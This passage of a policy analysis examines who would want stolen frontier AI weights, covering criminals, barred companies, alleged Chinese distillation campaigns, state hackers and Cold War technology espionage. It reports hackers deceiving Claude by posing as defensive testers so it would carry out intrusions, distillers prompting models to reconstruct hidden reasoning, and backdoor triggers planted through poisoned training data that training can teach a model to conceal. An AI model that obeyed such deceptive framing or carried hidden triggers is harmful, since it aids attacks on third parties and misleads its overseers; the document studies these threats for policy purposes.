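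Prices could help show which of these accounts is right. Suppose criminals could choose between hijacked access to the best closed model, which could still log and refuse their requests, and a hosted open model with its refusals removed. The gap in ability would matter a great deal to them if they paid ten times as much for the closed model, but little if they paid about the same for both. SecurityBrief US reports that Google found average underground prices for AI account credentials more than doubled in 2026. That could mean criminals increasingly value closed models, but better account protection or a general rise in AI use would also push prices up.

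Criminals' behavior after the release of a strong open model would be more revealing. If they abandoned hijacked accounts, open weights would be meeting their needs. If they kept using the accounts through several such releases, they might value the closed model's ability or merely the free computing. A group that already ran open models on its own large cluster would not need the free computing, so if it started offering money to employees of a leading developer, that would be strong evidence that it considered the remaining gap in ability worth the trouble of theft.

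## Companies barred from buying access

Some companies that cannot open an account with a leading developer could make better use of stolen weights than a hobbyist or a criminal gang, because they already have chips, engineers who can run a large model, and enough work for both. If such a company were allowed to buy access, its response would depend largely on whether it wants to use the model or compete with it.

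### Who may not buy

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products in China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. China also blocks many American services. Anthropic doesn't sell there either, but for some time Chinese companies could buy Claude through subsidiaries registered abroad.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars sales to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any business in which companies based in such regions hold more than 50 per cent, directly or through other firms. A software company in Singapore with a Beijing parent therefore can't buy Claude, although other companies in Singapore can. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff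 would prefer, and that such a company might use Claude to build a competing model.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) says the ban could reduce Anthropic's revenue by hundreds of millions. This is good evidence of demand from buyers who are now refused access, because Anthropic could lose that money only if companies with Chinese owners had been paying for accounts it could monitor. Some of them may have been training rival models, so the figure may include more than ordinary business use.

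Sanctions law can forbid a sale that a developer wants to make. American sanctions prohibit most dealings with Iran and North Korea, and with companies at least half owned by people or firms on the government's blocked list.

In 2026 the US government also restricted particular models, as described below, and limited the computing power that barred companies can rent. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced the limit on computing power in November (BIS, 2026). The bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country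 under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when the computing power goes to intermediaries that train or provide models for such companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 330 chips. The 32-chip installation assumed earlier for running a stolen model is less than a tenth of that, while the 390 chips in the break-even example exceed it. A barred company could therefore still rent enough foreign hardware to run stolen weights on a small scale, but would find it harder to rent enough to make the theft profitable.

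The same rule removed the export category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the regulation containing it. Removing the category probably changes little for a barred company, because there is still no developer willing to sell it the weights.

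### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would comply by disabling both models for everyone, because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

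The government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen involved only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The Commerce Department restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, adds that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent.

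Foreign customers had been paying for the model and accepting Anthropic's monitoring when a government withdrew their permission to use it. They still wanted the model, but the suspension cut off their access overnight. American customers lost it too, although the order wasn't aimed at them. The suspension lasted eighteen days, which is too short to show how a permanently barred company would behave, but customers in friendly countries learned that they could lose a leading model within hours.

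Most of the barred companies could easily keep working because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm advised clients to find every internal tool that used the two models, then switch it off or move it to another model after checking that the replacement was acceptable.

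In August, five Democratic senators warned of a longer-lasting reaction in a public letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They argued that customers who couldn't predict when the government would interrupt access would plan around the risk, and that companies and foreign governments might adopt Chinese models as a hedge. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory on an American trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the suspension.

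The share price reflected what investors expected customers to do, and other news may also have moved it. The senators' other example was Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. American models were available in that case, but their safeguards hindered the investigation. The senators make a plausible case that cut-offs drive customers towards open models, but they name no customer who switched because of one. They also don't suggest that anyone responded by seeking stolen weights.

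### Customers who lost a supplier

Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy shows more clearly how one customer responded to losing access. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent of it. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services within days. Nayara said that it had fully paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension.

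Nayara took Microsoft to court in Delhi and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Nothing suggests that Nayara looked for pirated software, which would have been little help because the company had lost a service that ran on Microsoft's servers. Customers who lose access to a closed AI model also lose a service that runs on the supplier's servers.

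Nayara would also have passed a simple ownership test, since no single barred owner held more than half of it. A company can pass such a test and still lose a supplier.

Cursor makes a popular tool for writing code with AI and offers customers models from several developers. In 2026 SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, agreed to buy Cursor. In August OpenAI told Cursor that it intended to end the company's access to OpenAI models, for reasons unrelated to nationality. Cursor had been a large paying customer, but it was about to belong to a competitor.

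A year earlier, Anthropic had similarly cut direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice. Windsurf responded by promoting Google's Gemini to its users, seeking capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and letting users connect their own Claude accounts. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access after a different company bought it.

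These cases are few, and all involve well-known companies that had lawyers, alternatives and a reputation to protect. A small firm that responded illegally would also be less likely to make the news. But the cases suggest that companies that are cut off first look for another supplier, and that a company that values independence will spread its work over several suppliers long before it considers theft.

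### Russia after the vendors left

Russia is a much larger test, because the whole country lost its normal way of buying business software. Microsoft stopped new sales there in March 2022, and SAP, Oracle, Adobe and other big vendors suspended sales or left. That June the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Russian web searches for pirated Microsoft software had risen by 80 to 250 per cent. Russian officials considered relaxing penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions.

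This is consistent with the idea of denied demand, which predicts that paying customers who can no longer buy will look for an illicit copy, but searches don't show how many people installed anything. Piracy was also common in Russia while the vendors were still selling there. BSA, the software industry's trade group, estimated that 62 per cent of the software on Russian computers in 2017 was unlicensed. Some of that piracy was presumably because of price, so only the increase after March 2022 can be attributed to the vendors' departure.

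Russian users have had little opportunity to go back to the legal product, because most of the vendors have stayed away and later sanctions restricted the supply of some business software. Many organisations moved to domestic products. Astra, which sells a Russian version of the Linux operating system, increased its revenue from about 5.4 billion roubles in 2022 to about 17 billion in 2024. Part of that growth came from a presidential decree that required operators of important infrastructure to stop using foreign software by the start of 2025. An organisation can also buy a domestic licence to satisfy an inspector and keep using Windows.

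The Russian figures support the claim that a ban can turn paying customers into pirates. They can't show whether those pirates would pay again if the ban ended, which is what the substitution test measures. Stolen weights would also attract fewer of them than unlicensed Windows, because Windows runs on a computer the office already owns and frontier weights need more hardware. For a barred company that wants AI, the nearest equivalents of a pirated Windows disc are a transfer station, which costs very little, and an open-weight model, which is legal.

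### What distillation shows about rival developers

Chinese AI developers have the skill and hardware to use a stolen frontier model, and American companies and agencies accuse them of using distillation to take a good deal from Claude and GPT without the weights. The alleged distillation is evidence of what the developers want.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a developer can use a rival's model. The developer can prompt it for worked examples to train on, or for the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer. It can also use the rival's model to clean errors out of its training data. Finally, it can use the rival's model as a grader. The developer's own model attempts a hard problem many times, the stronger model grades the attempts, and training reinforces whatever earned good grades.

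Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation attacks. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the Senate. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cyber defence agency, issued a joint advisory naming six companies. Two days later Anthropic published larger figures, which The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports.

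| Date (2026) | Accuser | Companies accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | About 28.8 million queries, about 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI, CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |
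| 10 September | Anthropic | Seven laboratories | 151 million exchanges from May to July by Alibaba-affiliated operators alone |

The rows may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. In February MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching evidence from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

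Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter export controls on China. The advisory from three government agencies supports the accusations, but Caixin Global says OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, so the advisory may not be independent of their claims. No court has tested those claims. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told the magazine that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

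China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice among AI companies everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, adds that the ministry considers the technique neutral and sees the advisory as an attempt to monopolise computing power. None of the six companies named in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment, according to its article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory claims only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government directed them.

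The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't address the allegation that these companies used fraudulent accounts to get round a ban. Developers often distil their own models into smaller ones, and in July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate uses of the technique with unauthorised extraction.

### How much of it is about price

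If the campaigns happened roughly as Anthropic describes, the money involved was small. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At the blended price of $10 per million tokens for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months before the report, the official bill would have been between $1.5 million and $4 million. Even if every token had been output, which cost $25 per million, the bill would have been at most $10 million, which three companies that train large models could have paid.

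CNAS overstates how much this data would add to a single company's training. It says that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger than the dataset of about 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. A third would be about 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset. DeepSeek's actual share, under 1 per cent of the exchanges, would be between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

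The figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, comes to between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens at Lambert's number of tokens per exchange. Those tokens would cost $11 million to $30 million at the $8 blend. In the earlier example, a $10 million theft broke even at 2 trillion tokens, so a company distilling on that scale is one of the few users that could conceivably save money by stealing the weights.

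Running stolen weights probably wouldn't have saved a laboratory money, because it wasn't limited to official prices. The laboratories mostly went through resellers, and at 15 per cent of the official rate the same tokens would cost between $1.7 million and $4.5 million, less than running stolen weights. The agencies also say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Price seems to have affected how these companies got access to Claude, but it doesn't explain why they wanted it.

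Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because a competitor could train on it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got round this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The Alibaba-affiliated operators also targeted reasoning. Someone with the weights could read the reasoning directly and produce as much of it as their chips allowed, without the risk of losing an account. Distillers are working to get part of what the weights would give them, which suggests that they would value the weights highly.

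Distillation also uses the victim's chips, as CNAS points out, which leaves more of China's limited supply free for training than theft would. But the saving is fairly modest. On the assumptions used earlier, producing the Alibaba-affiliated operators' tokens over three months would have occupied between 360 and 950 chips, which a company of Alibaba's size could provide.

A more important advantage of distillation is that the developer ends up with its own model. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. If they published Claude's weights, Anthropic could compare the files and prove the theft. A distilled model has different weights, so its owner can dispute how much it derives from another model. A developer with stolen weights could still use them privately to train its next model.

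### Why opening sales would not satisfy a rival

If Anthropic dropped its regional and ownership rules, an engineering firm in Shanghai could open an account and start work. Moonshot could open one too, but it would still need to disguise its requests if it wanted to train a competing model, the purpose alleged in February, because Anthropic's commercial terms, like those of OpenAI and Google, forbid this.

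Developers have good reason to keep these terms. CNAS reckons that helping a competitor costs an American developer more than it earns from the extra API use. On the estimate above, the Alibaba-affiliated operators' 151 million exchanges might have earned Anthropic $30 million at most, too little to make up for losing several months of its lead. OpenAI's treatment of Cursor suggests developers apply similar reasoning to American rivals.

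Opening sales might even make distillation harder to detect. Anthropic says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and hid its distillation traffic among ordinary customers' requests. Millions of lawful Chinese users would create more ordinary requests to hide such traffic among. On the other hand, resellers would lose many of the honest customers who help pay for their networks, and Anthropic could check the identity of anyone who opened an account directly. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

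### The test gives two answers

An ordinary business barred from buying access would probably give up stolen weights in exchange for a legal account. Companies with Chinese owners were paying Anthropic's prices until it stopped serving them, and an account would spare them the legal risk and the need for chips and engineers to run the model. Such businesses therefore want stolen weights mostly because they can't buy access legally.

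The main reason to doubt this is that a company that has lost access once may want insurance. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance each year of another cut-off, which would cost it $2 million in lost work. Complete protection would be worth $400,000 a year. If an open model could do three quarters of the work in an emergency, the stolen copy would add protection worth only $100,000 a year, while keeping 32 chips ready would cost about $1.5 million. The company could instead store the file and rent chips when needed, but it would still have taken the risk of the theft, and open models would probably overtake the copy within months. An ordinary business that wants insurance would therefore rarely have good reason to steal a closed model rather than keep an open one ready.

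A rival developer would keep the weights. The normal terms of access forbid the use it values most, so control drives its demand. This would be equally true of a developer in California. It is less certain that a rival would go as far as stealing the weights, because distillation currently gives Chinese developers part of the benefit at much lower risk.

That could change if American developers became much better at blocking distillation. Buyers who mainly wanted a low price would switch to another model if they lost their resellers, but a laboratory that depended on Claude to grade its training runs couldn't easily replace it. The laboratory might distil from another Chinese model that had already acquired some of Claude's abilities, hire more experts to write training data, or accept slower progress. It might also reconsider seeking stolen weights, particularly if its government was willing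 to help.

In some companies, different teams would want different things. Alibaba has thousands of programmers across its retail, logistics and cloud businesses who could use Claude as programmers elsewhere do, and it also trains the Qwen models. The programmers would probably be content with accounts, while the Qwen team would have reason to keep a copy of the weights. Anthropic can't easily sell accounts to the programmers while ensuring that the Qwen team never uses them, so its ownership rule excludes both groups.

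## States and their intelligence services

On the earlier assumptions, renting enough chips to run a frontier model for four months costs about $500,000. An intelligence service can afford that without earning anything from the model. A state's demand for stolen weights therefore depends less on this cost than on what the weights would add to the models it already has.

Most of the public evidence concerns China. In April, Lohn told a US congressional commission that China had little reason to steal American AI until recently, and that its reasons are now mixed (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He leads an AI and cybersecurity team at the Georgetown centre that Toner runs.

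### Why China might have done without

Lohn thinks the United States and China have different goals in AI. American companies want the most capable systems at any cost, in the hope of building AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China wants its models to be widely used, which doesn't require having the best one. Its companies give away models that are good enough for many jobs, which takes customers from American companies and reduces the influence Washington would have as the world's supplier.

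Lohn also points to China's own restrictions. American developers refuse to sell there, but China's internet censorship would block their services anyway. Washington loosened its controls on chip exports in late 2025, but the US Commerce Secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn takes this as a sign that Beijing will accept shortages to build its own industry. Beijing may also fear relying on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis.

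The claim about reach is open to doubt. Chinese developers may concentrate on cheap models because they are short of chips, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company is aiming for human-level AI. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that China wants to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a hard line on China. Even a country that wanted only reach would need to keep its free models close to the frontier, and a stolen model could help it do so.

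Censorship is also a poor guide to what the government wants for itself. China blocks ChatGPT partly to control what its citizens read, but that doesn't necessarily stop its hackers from using an American model. The chip figures are also ambiguous because, according to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips.

Fear of being cut off is a good reason to refuse a subscription but not a stolen file, which nobody can switch off. An order issued six weeks after the testimony led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). Any government that read the order had a new reason to want a model under its own control, whether it built, downloaded or stole one.

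### Whether a spy could trust a stolen model

Lohn gives another reason for caution, which is that a developer can train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular word or situation, known as a trigger. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when prompts said it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs, though this doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Researchers have planted triggers in models by including only 250 doctored documents in the training data. In code that leaked from Anthropic, outsiders found a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product.

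The possibility of a hidden trigger should lower the value of stolen weights too, since a trigger trained into the weights is copied with them. A thief can do more about it than a subscriber can, by keeping the model off the internet, inspecting its internals or training it further. But Mahmood warns that training against a trigger sometimes teaches the model to hide it.

How much a trigger in the model matters depends on what an agency uses the model for. If the agency wants a way into a foreign computer, it can test the model's answers on its own machine and loses little if some are bad. But if it uses the model to write software for its own ministries, it might install flaws that it doesn't find for years.

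The earlier algebra compared a stolen copy with legal access, but a state with a good open or domestic model has another choice. It can already run that model unobserved and alter it. Let *G* be the extra worth of the stolen model because it is better, *d* the expected harm from a hidden trigger, and *F* the cost of the theft, now including the expected cost of being caught. If the two models cost about the same to run, theft is worthwhile only when

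*G* − *d* > *F*.

The value of control does not affect this comparison because both models provide it. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that *G* is $50 million and *F* is $10 million. If the agency uses the model only to find software flaws and puts *d* at $5 million, theft is worthwhile. If it wants the model to write government software and puts *d* at $60 million, it should use its own. Distrust of foreign models therefore reduces demand for stolen ones, but least when the model is meant for hacking.

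### What Mythos changed

Lohn sees the new motive in hacking. Leading models have started to give whoever has them a tactical advantage in finding software flaws, and his main example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He argued that because Anthropic hadn't released it, China could learn what it could do only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws that their models have found, which makes the companies more attractive targets.

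At a meeting in Singapore that spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's delegates to give Beijing access to Mythos, and the delegates refused, according to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, which relays a *New York Times* report. The request did not formally come from the government, but informal talks of this kind often prepare the ground for diplomacy. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) still described private fear of the model in China that August.

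Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the June order followed suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. If the group did gain access, it could use the model, as the hobbyists on Discord could, but nothing suggests that it got the weights.

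An expert could learn most of what a model can do by using it for a few weeks, so China's inability to try Mythos better explains why it would want access than why it would want the weights. Curiosity about a restricted model also fades once a developer sells a similar one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, and returns with the next restricted model.

Stealing the list of unfixed flaws could even make stealing the weights unnecessary. The list is tiny compared with the several terabytes of weights, needs no chips to use, and is useful on the day it is stolen. Lohn adds that attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, then attack organisations that are slow to install it. The more flaws Mythos helps American defenders fix, the more of these leads a foreign service gets without stealing anything.

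An agency would need its own copy of a model as good as Mythos to gain the tactical advantage of searching for new flaws every day, in systems it chose, without anybody watching. The longer Chinese models take to catch up, the more such a copy is worth. Lohn estimated that they were about half a year behind, while some officials and industry figures cited by Highload thought the gap had grown to nine months or a year.

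### Spying through a monitored account

Chinese state hackers have already used an American model, Anthropic's Claude, that logged their activity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to mid-September 2025. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. A summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, reports that they went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

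Anthropic said the group got into a small number of its targets. It closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. The operators had sent the names of their targets to an American company, which could then reconstruct much of the operation. A private copy of the model would have avoided this exposure. The operators could have used an open model but presumably chose Claude because it worked better, so at least one state-backed group valued quality above secrecy.

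The case doesn't show that ordinary legal access would satisfy such a group. Anthropic's terms forbid the attacks, and the operators got what they wanted only by lying about who they were. They accepted monitoring while it failed to stop them. The evidence is also biased, because Anthropic can discover spies who use Claude but not those who run an open or stolen model on their own computers.

The hackers may also have been less cautious than the agencies they worked for, since a contractor paid by results may accept a risk that an intelligence officer would not. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate hacking group, which the US Justice Department exposed in August 2026, that worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army.

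By 2026 some Chinese state-affiliated groups were relying on open models. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 said that these groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and write malicious software. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek's model "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". Lee, who relays the finding, adds that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal use of them.

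That would fit a move away from monitoring, but the open models are also cheaper, and TeamT5 may not have been watching the groups that used Claude. The attacks also haven't required a frontier model. Lohn describes the tools and techniques in the Claude campaign as old and unsophisticated, and says the AI mainly contributed persistence. An open model may be enough for a group that needs only that.

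### What armies run on their own machines

The Chinese military's public tenders suggest that it mostly wants models it can install itself. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which military bodies mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies publish weights, so a unit can run the models on a closed network. Reuters linked the preference to Beijing's wish to depend less on Western technology.

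China's army has also used American weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including the army's Academy of Military Science had built a model called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogue records to help with intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this.

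Distrust of foreign technology didn't prevent Chinese military researchers from using a foreign model that they had their own copy of and could modify. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that an army which already uses American open models would also use stolen ones. That is plausible, but ChatBIT was a research project based on a small, dated model. The tenders show only what units buy openly, and no unit would openly seek help with a stolen model such as Claude.

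Much less is known about Russia. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber response team described malware that used a Qwen model, hosted by Hugging Face, to generate its commands. The team attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to a group linked to Russian military intelligence. An outside company could therefore record the requests, and the operators again seem to have accepted that for convenience.

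In its September 2026 account of distillation, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that one request sent through DeepSeek contained working credentials for the database of an unnamed Russian government body. Another, sent through Moonshot, came from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company and included internal code.

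In the Russian case, someone apparently gave a government password to a Chinese chatbot, which sent it on to an American company. One careless request is little evidence of Russian policy, but it shows why a government might prefer to run models on its own machines, even for routine administrative work. Russia can do that without stealing weights by using Chinese open-weight models.

### A lawful customer that objected to the terms

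The US Department of Defense had no difficulty buying Claude. The model was already available on classified government networks when the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on its use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons.

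In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, according to Semafor. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included comparable limits.

The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its model could support. Price played no visible part in the dispute, and neither did ordinary secrecy from the developer, since classified networks already kept the work separate from Anthropic's commercial service. A discount would not have helped, nor would a copy of Claude on the department's own site under the same terms.

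The Pentagon is a lawful customer whose demand is driven by control. In its contract dispute with Anthropic, it didn't need to steal the weights because it could change suppliers, put pressure on the company or go to court. Officials also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Foreign governments that want the same control have no such power over Anthropic. They can support a developer at home, as France does with Mistral, adapt open weights, or resort to espionage.

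### What people have actually taken

The known cases of spying on AI companies mostly involve documents and conversations.

| Case | What the person took or allegedly sought | Connection to a state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI intrusion, 2023 | Internal discussions of how the company develops its technology | None known |
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages about AI chips and data centres | Jury convicted him of economic espionage meant to benefit China |
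| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Recordings of meetings | None alleged in the charge |

When *The New York Times* revealed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI a year later, it reported that the company believed the attacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The attacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The case isn't evidence of a Chinese operation, though it is often cited as a warning about China.

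Ding's case is much stronger. Mahmood says the thefts followed an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers, and the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had also founded a company in China, so he stood to gain personally. He told a Chinese chat group that they needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He wanted to know how to build and run AI infrastructure, which he could not have learned from a set of weights.

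The case of Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is weaker than the first reports suggested. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications.

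In an October filing quoted by The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors suggested that former OpenAI engineer Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, they also alleged that he had used an internal tool to ask about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company Humain.

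In November, however, the prosecution acknowledged that it knew of no evidence linking Alfozan to a foreign government, to spying or to the theft of trade secrets. The judge granted bail and said there was "no spy story" before him. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* adds that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and what the prosecutor called trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Somebody may have wanted to hear what OpenAI's executives said, but the case has not yet established on whose behalf.

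Security researchers have shown that such information is much easier to reach than weights. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through ordinary business software and read meeting transcripts, salaries and messages about the company's most advanced models, but did not reach any weights. Earlier, in July, three researchers from Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI, but they did not reach any weights either.

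Spies may take documents rather than weights because documents are useful, or because weights are better guarded. Mahmood repeats a claim from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that insiders believe hostile states regularly steal frontier weights. If the insiders are right, the table is badly misleading. But they are anonymous, and Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case. The claim also does not specify a model, date or thief, so it is better treated as a rumour from people who might know than as evidence of what states want.

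### What the Soviet bloc bought and what it stole

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and its allies, so historical records can show what a state did when it could buy such technology and when it could not.

The Soviet Union sometimes waited for permission to buy restricted technology. In 1961 the US government blocked the Bryant company of Vermont from selling it 45 precision grinding machines needed to make tiny ball bearings. In 1972, when relations had improved, the US government allowed the sale of more than 160, and the Soviet Union bought them. It also bought machines illegally. In the early 1980s it spent about $17 million on Japanese milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Toshiba Machine exported the machines with false papers. These cases look like denied demand, since the Soviet Union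 was willing to pay for products that governments would not let it have.

A state that bought a milling machine could use it in secret, modify it and keep it for decades. The buyer got most of the control that an API customer lacks, so Soviet willingness to buy machines is weak evidence that a modern state would be content with a monitored account. It is better evidence that a state might be content to buy weights, if somebody would sell them.

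The Soviet Union also stole technology on a large scale. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 US government report, drew on documents that a KGB officer had passed to French intelligence. It estimated that in the late 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet military's collection programme brought in over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents. About half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents helped improve Soviet weapons and other military equipment. The US government was arguing for stricter export controls at the time, so these figures may be too high.

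The Soviet bloc didn't catch up in computers by copying IBM. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's copies began to appear in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. A country that steals a finished AI model could also stay behind, because the weights don't include the methods for producing the next one. It would have its first copy much sooner, though, because a file can be copied without a factory.

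The best measurement of what industrial spying achieved comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the surviving database of the East German foreign intelligence service, which recorded the information its informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. They matched each piece of information to an industry and tested whether industries that received more of it caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

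Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without East Germany's spying, its average productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points wider at the end of the Cold War. A small number of high-quality pieces of stolen information produced most of the gain, and the gain was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. They also found signs that spying displaced some of East Germany's own research.

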